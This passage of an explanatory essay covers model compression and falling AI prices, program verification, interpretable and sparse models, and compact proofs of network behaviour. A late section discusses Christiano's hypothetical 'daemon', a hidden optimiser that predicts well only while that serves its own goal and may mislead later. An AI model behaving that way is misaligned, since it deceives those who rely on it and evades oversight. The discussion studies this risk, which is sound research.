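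Smaller models are only one possible reason for the falling price. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster for all models together than for these, the difference suggests shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they put at 30% a year. The remaining factors multiply to give the total:

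| Yearly factor by which the price fell | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Stronger competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 3.3 |

"Everything else" includes distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Nobody has separated their effects, so compression accounts for an unknown part of the threefold yearly fall. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that greater use of distillation in strong models might help explain the difference, but they can't test this with their data.

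Newer estimates disagree about how fast prices are falling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the lowest price of completing tasks at a given level falls by a factor of 13 a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu's index differs from Epoch AI's measure in that it covers the list prices of models of every quality. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but this doesn't refute Epoch AI's figure, because Zhu had token counts for only a few of the models in Epoch AI's data.

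In Zhu's data, the whole decline came from new models, since the prices of existing ones barely changed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the cheapest current models match the best models from three months earlier on most professional tests and tests of multi-step work. Developers could achieve this by distilling each new flagship, or by using the same improved data and training methods for large and small models at once. Companies seldom publish enough to tell which.

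### Price, parameters and bits

A model can need less computation without being a shorter program. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Its 32-billion-weight student uses all its weights for every token, so the two need similar amounts of arithmetic per token, although R1 has 21 times as many weights to store.

Quantisation shortens a model's description without removing any weights. A model with 14 billion weights at 4 bits takes up 56 billion bits, less than half as many as one with 8 billion weights at 16 bits. Pruning individual weights also shortens the description, but some of the saving is lost. Removing half of 8 billion 16-bit weights saves 64 billion bits, but recording which ones remain can take up to 8 billion. The guarantees based on compressed size depend on these totals in bits, not on price or the number of weights.

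Long answers can also make a compact model slow to run. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 711 and solved far fewer problems. A student model that learns to reason like R1 also needs this extra running time.

Models that have to fit on a consumer graphics card provide better evidence about size. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best downloadable models of this kind are a year or less behind the leading ones. They are still long programs by Baum's standard. Even the smallest model distilled from R1 would take up 6 billion bits at 4 bits per weight, about 75 times his estimate for the human genome.

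### What shrinking loses

A list of unrelated facts, such as the birthdays of little-known composers, can't be reduced to a short rule, so a model that is too small has to leave some of them out. In experiments with invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models stored at most about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, so halving the number of weights would halve the number of facts that fit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per weight.

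R1's students show a similar difference between kinds of task. Shrinking the student from 32 billion weights to 1.5 billion lowered the MATH-500 score by about 10 points. The score on the science questions, which require more specialised knowledge, fell by 28 points to 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The programming score fell even further, so lost knowledge isn't the only explanation.

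Average scores can hide this kind of damage. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned image networks and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but the added errors were concentrated in a small share of images, especially unusual ones. A test of mostly common cases would have missed them.

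## Whether short programs are easier to inspect and verify

A program that predicts well may still fail badly in a case nobody has tested. To rule that out, someone has to read the program or prove something about it, and both seem easier if it is short. Tony Hoare argued for simplicity in his 1980 Turing Award lecture. He said that one way to design software is to make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies", and the other is to make it so complicated that no deficiencies are obvious. He considered the first way far more difficult.

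A well-known example of the first way is seL4, an operating system kernel, the program that controls what all other programs may do. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools.

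Daniel Matichuk and colleagues later studied several large proofs, including parts of seL4's. They found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proves, counting all the definitions the statement relies on. If those definitions include the code, halving the code should shorten the proof by more than half.

### Tiny machines that resist proof

Some very short programs are extremely hard to check. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves one cell at a time along an endless tape, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell in the version used here. A table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With five states, the table has ten entries and takes 44 bits to write down. The busy beaver problem is to find how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it halts. Solving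 it for five states requires establishing which five-state machines ever halt.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no halting machine of this size runs longer came only in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of rules that defines a five-state machine. The proof leaves each entry blank until a machine reaches it, and treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same machine. That leaves 181,385,789 machines. General procedures settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

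One of the 13 programs runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. All attempts to classify the behaviour of another, Skelet #17, had failed until Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never halts. The program is only 44 bits long, but the computer-checked version of the proof has almost 7,000 lines.

Antihydra is a six-state machine, so it takes 56 bits. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A calculation that treats odd and even as fair coin flips puts the chance of this below 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but when Blanchard and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it never happens. They expect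 a proof to be very hard because the rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which halves even numbers and turns an odd x into 3x + 1.

Slightly larger machines can encode famous questions. A machine with 25 states, or about 333 bits, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 748 states, or about two kilobytes, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, the machine runs forever, but this can't be proved from those axioms, and, as with Chaitin's limit, more computation would not help.

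### Short programs and short proofs

The shortest program for a task may not have a manageable proof. Suppose a program must never return an unsorted list. Proving this about a short, clever sorting routine may take a long argument. Adding a few lines that check the result and report an error if it is out of order makes the program longer, but the proof then only has to cover those lines. Similarly, seL4's programmers avoided some C features that would have complicated the proof, even where those features might have been convenient.

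A long proof is less of a problem if a computer can check it. The five-state proof has about 38,000 lines, but a reader who trusts Coq, the program that checks it, needs to read only a 121-line file with the theorem and its definitions. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

Formal verification works for properties such as halting and sortedness because they have short, exact definitions. Nobody has a comparable definition of recognising a dog or giving good advice. Halting is rarely a concern for learned models, since a decision tree or one pass through a network takes a limited number of steps. They are hard to verify because they accept enormous numbers of inputs and often have no exact specification. People who need to trust such a model therefore usually try to understand how it reaches its answers.

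### Models that fit on an index card

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use models people can read. The common alternative is a complicated model with a second model that explains it. Rudin objects that if the second model always agreed with the first, the first would be unnecessary, and if it agrees 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%. The second model can also match the first's predictions by using different factors. Criminal records and age correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model based on race could imitate a model that doesn't use race.

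Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
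- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

A judge can see at once that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a reason to expect that some accurate models are also simple. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible in its class. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in this set. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple and these are scattered at random, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one simple model is in the set. If only 0.1% of the models are in the set, the same chance requires 5,156 simple ones.

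Semenova and colleagues show that a large enough Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, must contain a simple model if every complex model has a simple one close to it and the loss changes smoothly. Nobody can measure this set for new cases, but similar accuracy across many different learning methods is an indirect sign that it is large. Finding the best simple model can be NP-hard, so Semenova and colleagues suggest running standard methods first to see whether the harder search is likely to be worthwhile. A large model produced this way can then set the accuracy target for a direct search for short programs, without being compressed itself.

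Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to data with a large random element. No model can predict the random part, so many different models do about equally well. When Rudin predicted manhole fires in New York, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The simple model also let engineers spot problems in the data. Images and text involve less randomness, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin says the effect may be weaker for such problems, and very complex neural networks dominate them.

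### Networks with few connections

A large network that no one can read as a whole might still contain short, readable parts. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to create such parts by training transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights at the start to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

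They then tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze the rest of the network at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely reduced performance, which confirmed that the network depended on it.

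The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the string ends.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with only one bracket. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the circuit revealed a fault that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

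Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train leading models this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that many of the nonzero ones have an understandable function, far more than in dense models.

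### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but the computation required grows exponentially with input length.

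The networks use a simple method. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and this simplicity allows a shorter proof. To prove that the network is right about 12, 31, 50, 7, we only have to check inputs that contain 50, end in 7 and use at most one other number, either 12 or 31. These checks also cover many other inputs.

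Still shorter proofs replace part of the network with a simple approximation and assume that whatever the approximation leaves out does as much harm as possible:

| Proof | Operations, approximately | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use worst-case estimates | 2 million | 70.2% |
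| The same with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows describe the same networks, whose true accuracy is 99.9%. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Among the short proofs that used the same approximation, the guarantee was better when the approximation fitted the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should give a proof that is both short and tight.

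The main obstacle is small errors that follow no pattern. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, where they add up, unless there is a reason they must cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the combined worst-case error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers.

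*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find a circuit and certify that it agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Earlier methods generally gave no such guarantee. The algorithms can also certify that the circuit is minimal in one of several precise senses.

### Could the smallest circuit contain an optimiser?

A program might also behave well only under the conditions in which people selected it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered this danger in 2018 in *Open question*, an informal online post. A search for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past may return what Christiano calls a "daemon", which pursues its own goal and predicts well only because that serves the goal. Under different conditions, it may make false predictions that serve the goal better.

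Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so each step of the computation needs its own gates. A circuit's size therefore reflects running time as well as program length. A short program with loops could run long enough to simulate a world with intelligent inhabitants, but a small circuit could not.

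There is an intuitive argument that the smallest circuit is safe. A daemon has to work out that good predictions serve its goal, and then make those predictions. Removing the gates for the first job should leave a smaller circuit that predicts equally well. But the two jobs may be so entangled that no efficient method can separate them. Even then, a smaller circuit might exist, but nobody could prove it by showing how to build one.

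Some tasks are direct counterexamples. If the task is to predict an opponent who chooses moves by simulating a goal-directed agent, the smallest accurate circuit may have to contain that agent. The opponent could behave differently in later games, and the circuit's predictions would then mislead anyone relying on them. A second objection applies more widely, even if such tasks are excluded. If a circuit has to solve thousands of different problems, a general procedure that searches for each solution may need fewer gates than a stored answer to every problem. A preference for small circuits then favours one that contains an optimiser, and good results on past problems don't fully determine that optimiser's objective.

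Some people who replied to Christiano looked for a better balance between program length and running time. A search that rewards only speed may return a table of the training examples, and one that rewards only brevity may return a program that is too slow to use. In the game of Go, good rules of thumb make a program longer and faster, but also less general. None of them identified a balance that would guarantee both good generalisation and the absence of daemons. Such a guarantee would also need a precise definition of a daemon, and there isn't one.

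### Clearer or more densely packed

Compression can make a program clearer by deleting code that does nothing or by replacing repeated code with one named function. But it can also remove things that help the reader. Web developers often "minify" their code with a tool that deletes comments and line breaks, and shortens names, such as totalPrice to t. The minified code behaves the same and takes up less space, but is much harder to read.

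A shortest program has no regularities left that would allow a much shorter description, because that description plus a small decoder would be a shorter program for the same output. A person may still be able to read such a program if it has only a few instructions. If it has a million, any explanation much shorter than the program itself has to leave something out.

Compactness may also make neural networks harder to read. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one by using each neuron for several unrelated purposes. Quantising the network doesn't make it easier to read, because all the connections remain in place.

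Gao and colleagues found that when they increased the total number of weights in their networks but kept the number of nonzero ones the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. The larger networks were therefore easier to inspect, but their descriptions were slightly longer, because specifying where the nonzero weights are takes more bits. For 10 million nonzero weights, it takes about 4.7 bits per weight if the network has 100 million positions and 8.1 bits if it has a billion.

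The timing of the shortening also mattered. Pruning a finished dense model for a single task left circuits 16 times larger than pruning a model that had become sparse during training. Gao and colleagues also start training with a dense network, so their method is a kind of large-first search, but the remaining weights can keep adjusting as others are removed.
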